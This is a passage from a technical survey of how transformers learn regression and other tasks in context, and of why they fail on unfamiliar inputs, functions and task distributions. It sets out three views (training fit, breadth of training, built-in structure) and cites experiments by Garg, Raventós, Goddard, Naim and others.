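They then trained such a layer on random regression tasks with ten dimensions and ten examples. Its predictions were almost identical to those of gradient descent, and so were its weights, after allowing for rescalings that don't change the output. Training had set the step size to the value that lowers the loss most on average over the training tasks. On inputs at other scales, the layer and gradient descent still had the same loss. Von Oswald and colleagues offer this as evidence that the layer runs gradient descent. But it also means that the layer keeps its old step size at the new scale, as in the example, which is bad for robustness.

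Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2024), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, show mathematically where training leads. They assume Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Lambda$ (a matrix that records how much the inputs vary in each direction), training prompts of $N$ examples, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. From a suitable starting point, a single linear attention layer converges to the best solution available to it. On a new prompt of $M$ examples, this solution predicts

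$$\hat{y} = x_{\text{query}}^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\right), \qquad \Gamma = \left(1 + \frac{1}{N}\right)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the variances and $I$ is the identity matrix. With long training prompts, $\Gamma$ is practically $\Lambda$. Least squares has the same form, except that in place of $\Gamma$ it uses the covariance of the inputs in the prompt itself. So the trained layer has a constant, fixed in training, where least squares has a measurement.

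Changing the distribution of hidden weights $w$ does not harm the layer's predictions, because $\Gamma$ does not depend on $w$. But the layer fails when the input covariance changes from $\Lambda$ to $\Lambda'$, because on a long prompt its prediction tends towards $x_{\text{query}}^\top \Lambda^{-1}\Lambda' w$, which is wrong whenever the two covariances differ. Doubling the inputs, for example, makes $\Lambda' = 4\Lambda$ and the prediction four times too large. When Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also trained on prompts whose covariances varied, the single layer remained brittle, though larger transformers with the usual nonlinear parts did better.

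Larger transformers can divide. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small transformer that computes the exact least-squares answer, using layer normalization for the division. Layer normalization is a standard component that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed spread. Some trained models relied mainly on this mechanism, though they also used others, and the experiment included no queries from outside the training distribution. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives another exact construction, which uses masked linear attention. The architecture can therefore represent a procedure that adjusts to the scale of its inputs. Experiments on full-sized regression transformers are needed to determine whether training selects such a procedure, and von Oswald and colleagues expect linear attention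 to explain only a limited part of what happens in those models.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The earliest tests gave mixed results. Garg and colleagues multiplied all the inputs in the prompt by a constant. Their 12-layer transformer's error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.043 when they doubled the inputs and to 0.58 when they tripled them. Shrinking the inputs also hurt, with an error of 0.013 at half the scale and 0.30 at a third. Least squares has no error at any of these scales. But a single gradient step with a fixed step size would have done far worse than the transformer, with a squared error nine times that of guessing zero on doubled inputs and 64 times on tripled ones. The transformer evidently makes some adjustment for scale, but only near the scale it trained on.

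Other changes to the inputs did little damage. When Garg and colleagues drew all the inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace of the 20 dimensions, the error after 40 examples was as low as usual. When the example inputs had one pattern of plus and minus signs and the query had another, the error rose only to 0.004. With inputs that varied much more in some directions than in others, the transformer matched least squares for the first ten examples and then stopped improving. Garg and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned linear regression with some generality, a fair conclusion for these shifts.

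Ahuja and Lopez-Paz tested harsher shifts. Their training inputs had ten dimensions and averaged zero in each, and they moved the average to 2 in every dimension for a mild shift and to 4 for a severe one. Even the mild shift raises the curvature of the regression loss along the direction of the shift to 41 times its training value, and the severe shift raises it to 161 times. A fixed step size of 1 would therefore multiply the error in that direction by −40 or −160. The transformers got only gradually worse under the mild shift, but under the severe shift they no longer learned from the examples. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also trained simpler networks that average over the examples without attention, and these became erratic even under the mild shift. For both types of network, the ranking on familiar prompts did not predict the ranking on shifted ones.

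Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, used the same 12-layer design with 20-dimensional inputs but drew all the training inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace. The transformer did well on new prompts from that subspace. Its error was much higher on prompts from the ten remaining dimensions, or from all twenty, while least squares worked equally well on all of them. When prompts mixed familiar and unfamiliar directions, the error rose gradually with the unfamiliar share. The transformer's errors also differed from those of least squares applied only to the part of the input inside the training subspace, so it was not simply running that procedure. Training two or three times as long made no appreciable difference.

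This failure is clear but rather unsurprising, because the training loss barely constrains how the input layer treats a direction in which no training input has a component. The closest parallel among learned optimizers is VeLO's clock when a run continues past its planned end. Garg and colleagues' similar-looking subspace test is much easier, because their transformer had trained on all twenty dimensions and only had to handle prompts confined to ten.

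Hill and colleagues also report that, on familiar prompts with more examples than dimensions, least squares is several orders of magnitude more accurate than the transformer. They take this as evidence that the transformer does not run least squares at all. The gap matters less for robustness, because almost any approximation is much less accurate than an exact formula.

### Unfamiliar functions

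Changing the hidden function while keeping the inputs the same tests whether a badly chosen step size can explain all the failures. The prediction after one gradient step is proportional to the outputs in the prompt, so if all the outputs triple, the prediction triples too, as it should. A transformer whose only defect was a fixed step size would therefore pass any test that only scales up the hidden weights.

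Garg and colleagues' transformer stayed fairly accurate when they scaled up the hidden weights. Its error after 40 examples was 0.0016 when they doubled the weights and 0.028 when they tripled them, far lower than when they scaled the inputs by the same factors. But *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that, on problems with five unknowns and twenty equations, a 12-layer transformer was brittle when the output values came from a new distribution. Gradient descent stayed accurate on these problems. Its speed of convergence depends on the spectrum of the input matrices, which was unchanged.

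Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, give the fullest account of this failure. They trained a separate 12-layer transformer from scratch for each degree of one-variable polynomial from 1 to 6. The inputs and coefficients were random numbers between −1 and 1, and a prompt held up to 41 points. At test time they kept the input range but drew the coefficients from a wider one, between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. A few noiseless points determine the polynomial, so polynomial regression stays exact at any $\sigma$. The entries below are mean squared errors, except in the second row, which divides the error by the error from always guessing zero.

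| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 7 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, degree 1 | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.4 | 27.1 |
| The same, relative to guessing zero | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Transformer, degree 6 | 0.0009 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 14.7 | 37.7 |
| Kernel ridge regression, degree 1 | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

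Kernel ridge regression is a standard method for fitting curves, used here with a polynomial kernel and settings fixed in advance. Its error also grows but stays tiny.

Naim and colleagues describe the transformer's error curve as a cliff. The raw errors exaggerate the change because they grow with the size of the answers, so the relative errors in the second row are a better guide. The relative error rises a thousandfold between $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, even though about a quarter of the lines at $\sigma = 2$ have both coefficients within the training range, and then climbs steadily. A relative squared error of 0.65 means that a typical prediction is off by about 80% of the size of a typical answer. The curves for the six degrees are similar, which would be surprising if each model had learned the regression method appropriate to its degree.

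It is less clear why Garg and colleagues' transformer tolerated larger weights so much better. One likely reason is that its training data were Gaussian, so its prompts occasionally included outputs three times the typical size. In contrast, a line with both coefficients between −1 and 1 never goes above 2 on the training inputs.

The size of the numbers is only part of the problem. Naim and colleagues trained another model on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0, and the error rose sharply even though the magnitudes were the same. In a ten-dimensional task with nonlinear functions, the relative error was 0.23 on familiar prompts, 0.79 when the outputs were ten times as large, and 0.77 when the range of the inputs was only three times as wide.

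With new kinds of function, in-context learning looks more like choosing among known options. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of function types, using about a billion prompts. One mixture combined linear functions that use all 20 inputs with linear functions that use only two. The resulting model did almost as well on each type as a model trained on that type alone, so having to identify the type from the examples barely hurt its performance. A model trained only on the two-input functions did badly on the 20-input ones, even though both types are linear.

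Another mixture consisted of straight lines and cosine waves in one dimension. The model fitted either type well. When Yadlowsky and colleagues gave it points from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, it did reasonably well when one dominated, but its predictions were erratic when both contributed substantially. It also failed on waves with frequencies far from the training average of 1. Only about 100 of the billion training prompts had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5.

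The weighted sum is a hard test to interpret, because a statistician who was certain that every curve is either a line or a wave would also fit it badly, and the training data justified that certainty. Hill and colleagues found something similar when they restricted the hidden weights, not the inputs, to a subspace. When the weights came from that subspace, the error levelled off after about as many examples as the subspace has dimensions. With five dimensions, this is much sooner than least squares could manage in the full twenty. The model failed on weights from outside the subspace. It had learned a faster method for a narrower class of problems, the kind of specialization that Andrychowicz and colleagues wanted from optimizers.

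### Architecture or training?

According to the first view, in-context learning fails because training selected its procedure on limited tasks. But Naim and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the transformer architecture and identify two bottlenecks.

One is the normalization just before the output. Layer normalization takes the list $z$ of $d$ numbers at the query's position, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each by a learned number and adds another. Writing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the two lists of learned numbers, Naim and colleagues show that

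$$\lVert \mathrm{LN}(z) \rVert_2 \;\le\; \lVert \gamma \rVert_\infty \sqrt{d} + \lVert \beta \rVert_2$$

The left side is the length of the normalized list. The right side depends only on the model's weights, and in these models $\sqrt{d}$ is 16. Since the final step is a continuous function of the normalized list, there is some number $B$ that the prediction can never exceed in size, whatever the prompt:

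$$|\hat{g}(x)| \le B \quad \text{for all } x$$

Every non-constant polynomial goes beyond $B$ somewhere, so no transformer of this kind can fit one over all inputs. In the experiments, the predictions did level off at fixed values as the query moved away from the training range. The theorem does not give the size of $B$, so we cannot tell from it whether the limit matters at $\sigma = 2$ or only much further out.

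Removing the final normalization tests whether the limit explains the whole failure. Deleting the normalization from a trained model made its predictions inaccurate even on familiar prompts, with an error of 434 at $\sigma = 1$, but this is a poor test because the output layer had only received normalized numbers. Naim and colleagues therefore trained a new model without the final normalization. It was very accurate on familiar prompts but failed on the wider coefficients much as before. They also multiplied all the outputs in familiar prompts by a constant. Least squares scales its predictions by the same constant, but the predictions of both transformers, with and without the final normalization, grew more slowly than the outputs in the prompts.

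The other proposed bottleneck is attention. Softmax weights depend exponentially on the gaps between match scores. If one position outscores each of 80 others by 2, it receives at least 8% of the weight, and if it outscores them by 8, at least 97%. As the query moved outside the training range, the gap between the top two scores in the first layer widened, and the weight became concentrated on fewer positions. Naim and colleagues measure this concentration by the effective context size, $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, where $a_j$ is the weight on position $j$. This equals the number of positions when all weights are equal, and 1 when one position has all the weight. The effective context size fell to about 1.8 when queries were drawn from a range nine times as wide as in training. The prediction therefore draws on very few of the examples, at least in that layer.

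The evidence that concentrated attention causes the errors is weaker. The measurement used queries outside the usual range, whereas the errors in the table above came from ordinary queries with larger coefficients. Flattening a trained model's attention did not restore its accuracy, and neither did training a model with flatter attention. Other architectures, including some whose attention has no softmax, also failed on the larger coefficients. The table gives their mean squared errors for degree 1. For comparison, always guessing zero would give an error of about 1.8 at $\sigma = 2$, 11 at $\sigma = 5$ and 44 at $\sigma = 10$.

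| Model, trained from scratch | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.1 |
| No final normalization | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 5.11 | 36.0 |
| Flatter softmax attention | 0.000007 | 0.07 | 4.81 | 30.4 |
| Linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 3.47 | 29.7 |
| Two layers, attention only | Below 0.005 | 0.03 | 6.26 | 39.2 |
| Averaging network with no attention and no normalization | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 7.77 | 41.9 |

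The network in the last row encodes each example separately, averages the results, and combines the average with the query. It has neither of the two bottlenecks, yet it did worse than the transformer at every $\sigma$. Like the other five models, it was trained on coefficients between −1 and 1. This supports the first view better than it supports an explanation specific to transformers, although the bound on the output still limits any model with a final normalization.

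Hill and colleagues looked for traces of the training distribution inside the model. For each prompt, they collected the lists of numbers that the transformer holds just before its output layer and calculated the directions in which these lists vary most. The top two directions were nearly the same for all familiar prompts. They call this regularity a spectral signature and used it to build a simple test, designed to accept 95% of familiar prompts. The test accepted 94% of new prompts from the training subspace but only 19% of prompts from the unfamiliar one. For a transformer trained on all 20 dimensions, it accepted 91% and 93%, so the signature depends on the training data and not on something peculiar to the second subspace. Prompts that fitted the signature better also tended to have lower errors.

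The output layer seems to depend on this regularity. For familiar prompts, the top two directions account for about 90% of the output layer's weights, measured by squared length, but for unfamiliar prompts they account for only about 35%. So the output layer reads the answer from fixed directions, and the model does not reliably represent the answer along them when the prompt is unfamiliar. Hill and colleagues have not worked out how the signature arises in training, and its correlation with error does not show that it causes the error.

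### What carries over

These experiments confirm the general form of the first view. In-context learning procedures fit their training prompts closely and can fail on problems that are no harder by any outside measure. The stronger claim, that they fail in the same way as learned optimizers, holds exactly for a single linear attention layer and its step size. It does not hold for deep transformers, which do much better than a fixed step size on larger inputs and worse on larger coefficients. VeLO's failures are therefore a reason to test a transformer on unfamiliar prompts, but they do not reliably predict which prompts it will fail on.

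The standard of success also differs. Least squares is harder to match than tuned Adam because it has the right form of the function built in. Naim and colleagues go further and require accuracy on every possible input, which their own theorem shows a standard transformer cannot achieve. A model can miss that standard and still have learned a good deal. With coefficients from twice the usual range, the transformer's squared error was 98% lower than that of guessing zero, and with coefficients from ten times the range it was still about a third lower. Yadlowsky and colleagues' model likewise handled weighted sums that were close to one of its familiar types.

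For some systems, the results apply without much extrapolation. Naim and colleagues point out that people already use small transformers trained from scratch for tabular prediction, reinforcement learning and scientific estimation, where the data in use often differ from the training data. Applying the results to language models takes much more extrapolation because these models are far larger and train on text. Evidence on how they handle unfamiliar tasks has to come from tests on them. Garg and colleagues found that larger models usually coped better with shifted prompts, but their largest had only 9.5 million weights. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat their own one-dimensional experiments with numbers coded as tokens, as in a language model, and could not get the model to train properly.

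The other obvious difference is the training data. Experimenters trained most of these transformers on one narrow distribution so that they could test them outside it. Hill and colleagues withheld ten of the twenty dimensions entirely, and they contrast this with an experiment by Goddard and colleagues (2024), whose training tasks did not leave out whole dimensions. Hill and colleagues also found that a transformer trained on inputs at one, two and three times the usual scale degraded much less at other scales than one trained on a single scale.

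## The view that broader training removes the failures

Hill and colleagues' success with training on several input scales fits a more optimistic view of inner learning algorithms. On this view, the algorithms fail on tasks outside the range covered in training, and training on enough tasks would extend that range past anything a user is likely to try. VeLO was the largest attempt to do this for learned optimizers, but the text that language models learn from contains far more kinds of task. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, attribute large models' success on unfamiliar tasks to this diversity.

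Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* that some tasks will be missing from even the broadest training. So adding tasks to the training set is not enough unless the training also produces a procedure that works on the missing ones.

### The best predictor for the training tasks

On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, perfect training would not produce such a procedure. As Ahuja and Lopez-Paz proved, the ideal predictor for the training tasks outputs the average answer given the prompt, and computing that average requires the probability of each possible task given the examples. For linear functions whose outputs contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, Bayes' rule gives

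$$p(w \mid \text{prompt}) \;\propto\; \pi(w)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i}(y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2\Big)$$

The prior, $\pi(w)$, is how common the task $w$ was in training, and the exponential is large when $w$ fits the examples. The prediction is the average of $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$, weighted by the product of the two. If a task never occurred in training, its prior is zero, so its weight stays zero no matter how many examples there are.

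Suppose the training tasks were only $w = 1$ and $w = 3$, with noise of variance 0.25, and a user's prompt comes from $w = 4$. After a single example with $x = 1$ and $y = 4$, the task $w = 3$ is about nine million times as probable as $w = 1$, so the predictor's estimate of $w$ is almost exactly 3. Further examples move it even closer to 3. A predictor with a Gaussian prior of variance 1 would estimate 3.2 after one such example and 3.9 after ten of them.

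Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, work out what happens with tasks that are rare but not absent. They prove that after $T$ examples, the expected mismatch between the true task $\theta^*$ and the tasks that still look probable is at most

$$\frac{c}{T}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right)$$

where $c$ depends only on how one measures the mismatch. Because of the logarithm, making a task a thousand times rarer adds only about 7 to the factor that multiplies $c/T$. With a prior of exactly zero, the error no longer vanishes as examples accumulate. On this account, a little training on a kind of task goes a long way, but a complete gap is fatal.

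### How many tasks are enough

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether gaps really are fatal. They drew a fixed list of tasks, each consisting of eight random weights from a Gaussian, and trained transformers on prompts that used only tasks from the list, with fresh inputs and noise each time. Every other task therefore had a prior of zero. The best predictor for such a training set is a weighted average of the listed tasks. The best predictor for the whole Gaussian is ridge regression,

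$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

which is least squares with a small correction for noise. Raventós and colleagues compared the transformers' predictions with both formulas.

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the average over listed tasks, which made it as good as possible on those tasks but poor on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more prompts per task made the model worse on new tasks, while above it, more prompts brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though the list of tasks stayed the same. At 32,768 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression even on weights midway between two listed tasks.

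So training found a procedure that solves tasks that had zero prior probability, even though its training loss was higher than that of the best predictor for the list. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. They also tested two simpler explanations. If the transformer remembered the tasks imprecisely, it should do no better than an average over blurred copies of them, but it beat that average even with the best amount of blurring. If it had not trained for long enough, more steps should raise the threshold, but for a smaller model, four times as many steps made no difference. They suspect implicit regularization, a tendency of the training process to settle on certain solutions without any explicit penalty on the others.

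The threshold grows slowly, which is encouraging for the breadth view. It rose from roughly 16,000 tasks to 65,000 as the number of dimensions rose from 8 to 32, whereas the number needed to fill the space of tasks grows exponentially. Model size may complicate this, since extra width or depth raised the threshold for the smaller model, though extra width made no difference to the larger one. At the other extreme, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, show that a single linear attention layer needs only a small number of tasks. It probably helps that such a layer has little room to store a list of tasks.

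It is less clear that the general procedure lasts. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) study documents whose words are drawn at random from one of $D$ fixed topics, each with its own word frequencies over a vocabulary of $K$ words. A specialised predictor works out which known topic a document comes from and uses that topic's frequencies. A general predictor counts the words so far. If the word $a$ has appeared $C_a$ times in the first $t$ words, the predictor gives it a probability of $(C_a + 1)/(t + K)$ of coming next. This method also works for topics that were not in training.

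Their theory predicts that the counting rule appears first, after an amount of data that doesn't depend on the number of topics. The specialised predictor takes over once the words in the training set well outnumber the $D(K-1)$ free parameters of the topics. Adding topics delays this but doesn't prevent it. A one-layer transformer trained on 512 topics behaved as predicted. Its loss on new topics fell at first, then rose as it specialised.

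This is hard to reconcile with the regression result. A list of 32,768 tasks with eight weights each contains about 260,000 numbers, and Raventós and colleagues' standard training run used about two billion examples. If the same count applied to regression, their transformer should have specialised long before training ended. Perhaps a list of regression tasks is harder for gradient descent to store than a table of word frequencies, but neither experiment tests this.

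### How much of the space they cover

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same Gaussian as the listed ones, whereas Goddard and colleagues left a whole region of the task space out of training. Their tasks were ten-dimensional weight vectors of length 1, which lie on a sphere, and the training tasks came from a cap around one pole. A cap with a half-angle of 90° is a hemisphere, and one of 180° is the entire sphere. They trained twelve transformers on caps with half-angles from 15° to 180°, drawing a new task for each prompt of up to 50 examples. Then they tested each model on bands 5° wide at increasing distances from the pole.

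Models trained on caps of less than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With caps of about 120° or more, the error was low and nearly the same everywhere, including at the opposite pole. With noise of variance 0.25 in the outputs, this change happened at about 135°.

The Bayes-optimal predictor for a cap cannot solve tasks outside it. At best, it picks the nearest task inside. For a cap of 120° and a test task at 175°, the nearest training task is 55° away, and using it gives an expected squared error of $2 - 2\cos 55°$, or about 0.85, compared with 1 for guessing zero. Even below the transition, models trained on caps of 45° or more generalized outside the cap to some extent. As in Raventós and colleagues' experiment, a transformer can solve the missing tasks only because training did not make it the Bayes-optimal predictor for its training tasks.

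Despite the name, a training cap can cover most of the sphere. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of the surface, and a 135° cap over 99%. But the share covered doesn't seem to determine where the transition occurs, because Goddard and colleagues found it at about the same angle in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75%. Depth made no difference either in models with two, three or ten layers.

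To combine this kind of diversity with the number of tasks, they trained 480 models: twelve half-angles, ten list lengths from 4 to 2,048 tasks, and four repeats of each combination. They counted a model as successful if its normalized error was below 0.01. Three regimes emerged:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks near the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Failure | Failure |
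| Many, from a small cap | Success | Failure |
| Many, from a large cap | Success | Success |

The boundaries run diagonally across the grid, so the outcome depends on both the number of tasks and their spread. Training on few tasks from a wide cap gave poor results even on new tasks inside the cap, presumably because the training tasks were too thinly spread.

### Which gaps get filled

Kwon and colleagues give a mathematical explanation of why some gaps are harmless. They study a single linear attention layer whose training tasks all lie in a subspace, a flat slice of the full space with $r$ dimensions. With long prompts, the trained layer predicts $x_{\text{query}}^\top P w$, where $P$ projects the true weights onto that slice and discards the rest. If the test tasks come from another slice at an angle $\theta$ to the first, the error is

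$$r \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

Guessing zero would give an error of $r + \sigma^2$. The layer therefore makes a quarter of the avoidable error at 30° and does no better than guessing zero at 90°.

Now suppose half the training tasks come from one slice and half from another at right angles to it. The projection $P$ then covers both slices and every slice in between. Tasks from those intermediate slices had zero probability in training, but the layer solves them with an error that approaches the noise level as prompts get longer. A six-layer transformer showed the same pattern in 20 dimensions. Kwon and colleagues also trained a transformer on prompts that each used a multiple of one of three cosine waves, and it could then fit mixtures of all three.

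Yadlowsky and colleagues' model failed on a similar-looking test with mixtures of lines and waves, probably because their waves varied in frequency, so no small fixed set of functions spans them. Kwon and colleagues suggest that when a model seems to succeed outside its training distribution, the test task often lies in the span of the training tasks.

Span alone cannot explain when deep transformers generalize, because even a 15° cap spans all ten dimensions and Goddard and colleagues' models still failed outside it. The results may differ because Kwon and colleagues' training tasks include $-w$ as often as $w$, while a cap smaller than a hemisphere contains no opposite pairs. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning through the Lens of Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, a 2026 paper that also defines diversity by subspaces, reports that diversity speeds up training too. The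 model first learns what the tasks have in common and then quickly learns their differences.

Training tasks can also vary in a direction, but only slightly. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) measure how well training and test tasks match in this respect in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. A simple version divides the variance of the test tasks in each direction by that of the training tasks and averages the results. With two directions and training variances of 1.8 and 0.2, identical test variances give a mismatch of 1, and swapping them gives about 4.6. Their own measure also accounts for how well a model can learn the training variances from a limited number of tasks and from short, noisy prompts. They derived it for linear attention, but it also ranked test distributions by difficulty in a two-layer transformer with softmax attention,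 with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the simple ratio.

In their analysis, adding tasks from the training distribution reduces the error when training and test tasks match well, but can increase it when they match badly.

For shifts that change only how often tasks occur, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a guarantee. They show that the error on a test distribution $\mu$, beyond unavoidable noise, is at most

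$$4B\sqrt{\big(\chi^2(\mu, \pi) + 1\big)\,\mathcal{E}} \;+\; 2\,\mathcal{E}^*_\mu$$

Here $B$ bounds the size of the answers, $\mathcal{E}$ is how far the transformer falls short of the ideal Bayesian predictor on its training distribution $\pi$, and $\mathcal{E}^*_\mu$ is the ideal predictor's own error on the test tasks. The quantity $\chi^2$ grows as tasks become more common at test time than they were in training. If every test prompt comes from a kind of task that made up 1% of training, $\chi^2 + 1$ is 100, and $\mathcal{E}$ has to be 100 times smaller to keep the first term the same.

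Large enough transformers with enough training data can make $\mathcal{E}$ arbitrarily small, so broader training works in this setting much as its advocates hope. But if the test tasks never occurred in training, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The average shortfall can also be small even when the shortfall on a minority of tasks is large, much as VeLO typically performed well but had trouble with gradients from evolution strategies.

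### What breadth costs

A specialised procedure often does better on the tasks it specialises in. Goddard and colleagues compared their models with least squares on tasks from inside each model's cap. On short prompts, models trained on caps up to about 90° did better than least squares, because they could use the restricted range of tasks to infer what the examples left undetermined. The general models performed about as well as least squares, but unlike least squares they never reached zero error after ten noiseless examples. Too much specialisation hurt performance on long prompts, where the model trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares.

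Azizian and Hasan study the same trade-off through the tails of the training distribution, which describe how quickly extreme tasks become rare. For a one-dimensional task ten standard deviations from the centre, the factor $\log(1/\pi(\theta^*))$ in their bound is about 51 if the training distribution is Gaussian. It is only about 10 for a Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has the same variance but heavier tails. Heavy tails should therefore make unusual tasks much easier to identify from a prompt. They also make it harder to learn from a limited list of tasks, because a small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution represents its extremes poorly.

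Their linear regression experiments are consistent with this. Given unlimited training tasks, transformers trained on light-tailed distributions did best under small shifts, and those trained on heavy-tailed ones did best under large shifts. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed advantage disappeared. Azizian and Hasan also tested random processes in which past values influence later ones. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when that influence was strong, but barely changed it when the influence was weak. Text has similar long-range dependences, so training on text may require more tasks than training on independent examples would.

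In Letey and colleagues' solvable model, when training tasks are scarce, concentrating them on the most important directions can work better than copying the test distribution, even when that distribution is known exactly. The advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

In *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty* (2026), Cao, Trinh and colleagues replaced the usual Gaussian weights, inputs and noise with skewed, correlated or heavy-tailed ones, and the transformers matched or beat classical methods. When the hidden weights were all positive, for example, the transformer beat least squares on prompts of up to about 30 examples. Under noise with infinite variance, least squares stopped improving with more examples, while the transformer kept improving. These results might look like direct evidence that transformers withstand shifts.

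But the models tested on unusual inputs had been trained on the same kind of inputs, and Cao and colleagues describe the comparisons with classical methods as using matched priors. These results show that a transformer can learn a good procedure for each of many distributions, which is useful in practice. They are evidence of successful specialisation, but they don't show what happens when a model trained on one of these distributions is tested on another.

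### Coverage of one thing at a time

Most of the evidence for broader training concerns the direction of the hidden weights. Learned optimizers, and transformers in regression, also failed when the scale of the numbers, the length of the run or the kind of task changed.

Goddard and colleagues found that models trained on caps of 45° or more also solved tasks whose weight vectors were shorter than 1, although every training task had a weight vector of length exactly 1. This result is only partly encouraging about robustness to scale, because shorter weights produce smaller outputs, and the failures that Naim and colleagues documented came from larger ones. Broader training did improve robustness to scale in Hill and colleagues' experiment, but that training covered a wider range of scales.

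Training also has to cover a wide enough range of inputs, not only tasks. In one version of their experiment, Goddard and colleagues drew tasks from the whole sphere and restricted only the inputs to a cap. They found a less clear transition, at about 105°, and suggest that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's transformers failed on shifted inputs because the training inputs were not diverse enough.

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, show that training on inputs that span the right space is not always enough. In their model, every input is one of a fixed set of perpendicular vectors, and a single softmax attention layer learns to look up the example whose input equals the query. They then replace these vectors with a different perpendicular set. If the new set lies entirely outside the space spanned by the old one, the layer does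 no better than random guessing. Even if both sets span the same space, the layer can do no better than guessing on some queries, because its match score may no longer be highest for the right example. The tasks come from the same Gaussian throughout, so training on more of them would not help.

Broad training in one respect did not always prepare a model for variation in another, and length is the clearest example. VeLO coped with an unfamiliar graph network but not with very long runs on it. Neither Raventós and colleagues nor Goddard and colleagues tested prompts longer than those in training, so we can't infer anything about length from their thresholds. On new kinds of function, even a billion training prompts did not prepare Yadlowsky and colleagues' model for frequencies that were very rare in those prompts.

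A training set therefore has to be broad in each respect that may change in use. It is an open question whether the set also has to include combinations of these changes, such as long prompts with large numbers and an unusual function. If it does, the number of cases to cover grows very quickly. Kwon and colleagues' result suggests it may not, at least when new tasks are sums of old ones.

### A threshold for text?

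Nothing suggests that the figure of 120° itself would apply to language. It already varies within Goddard and colleagues' own experiments:

| Problem | Half-angle at the transition |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, no noise | About 120° |
| Linear regression, noise of variance 0.25 | About 135° |
| Linear regression, with the inputs restricted instead of the tasks | About 105° |
| Classification with a linear rule | About 135° |
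| Small nonlinear network, all weights on one sphere | About 60° |
| The same network, each layer's weights on a separate sphere | About 135° |

The last two rows use the same network and differ only in how the experimenters sampled its weights, yet the angle more than doubles. The angle between tasks depends on how they are represented, and there is no agreed way to represent the tasks in a body of text. Raventós and colleagues' threshold doesn't transfer readily to other settings either, because it depends on the number of dimensions, the amount of weight decay and, for small models, model size. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks or measure their diversity.

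The existence of a transition is more likely to carry over than its location. Transitions appeared in linear regression, classification and nonlinear regression, and Raventós and colleagues think they may explain how language models solve tasks quite unlike their training text. They also conclude that adding data without adding more kinds of task can make in-context learning worse. Azizian and Hasan expect text pretraining to benefit more from a long tail of unusual tasks than from a mixture made up almost entirely of common ones, though they tested only numerical problems.

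The breadth view also has to account for learned optimizers that transfer well without broad training. Celo2 was meta-trained on only four tiny tasks but worked far outside that set, so the number of tasks cannot explain its transfer.

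## The view that built-in structure decides

On the third view, Celo2 transferred from four tiny tasks because its designers had fixed in advance much of what other optimizers have to learn. A learned procedure works outside its training tasks if its form rules out the worst mistakes. Training on more tasks gives the same protection but takes more compute. Thérien and colleagues argue that meta-training on networks of every size would probably produce an optimizer that works on every size, but would take too much compute to be practical.

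Learned optimizers are a good way to test this view because several groups started from nearly the same small network of 197 weights and changed mainly what surrounds it.

### Adding a known descent step

Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, ask when training with a learned optimizer is stable. They analyze a bowl-shaped loss,

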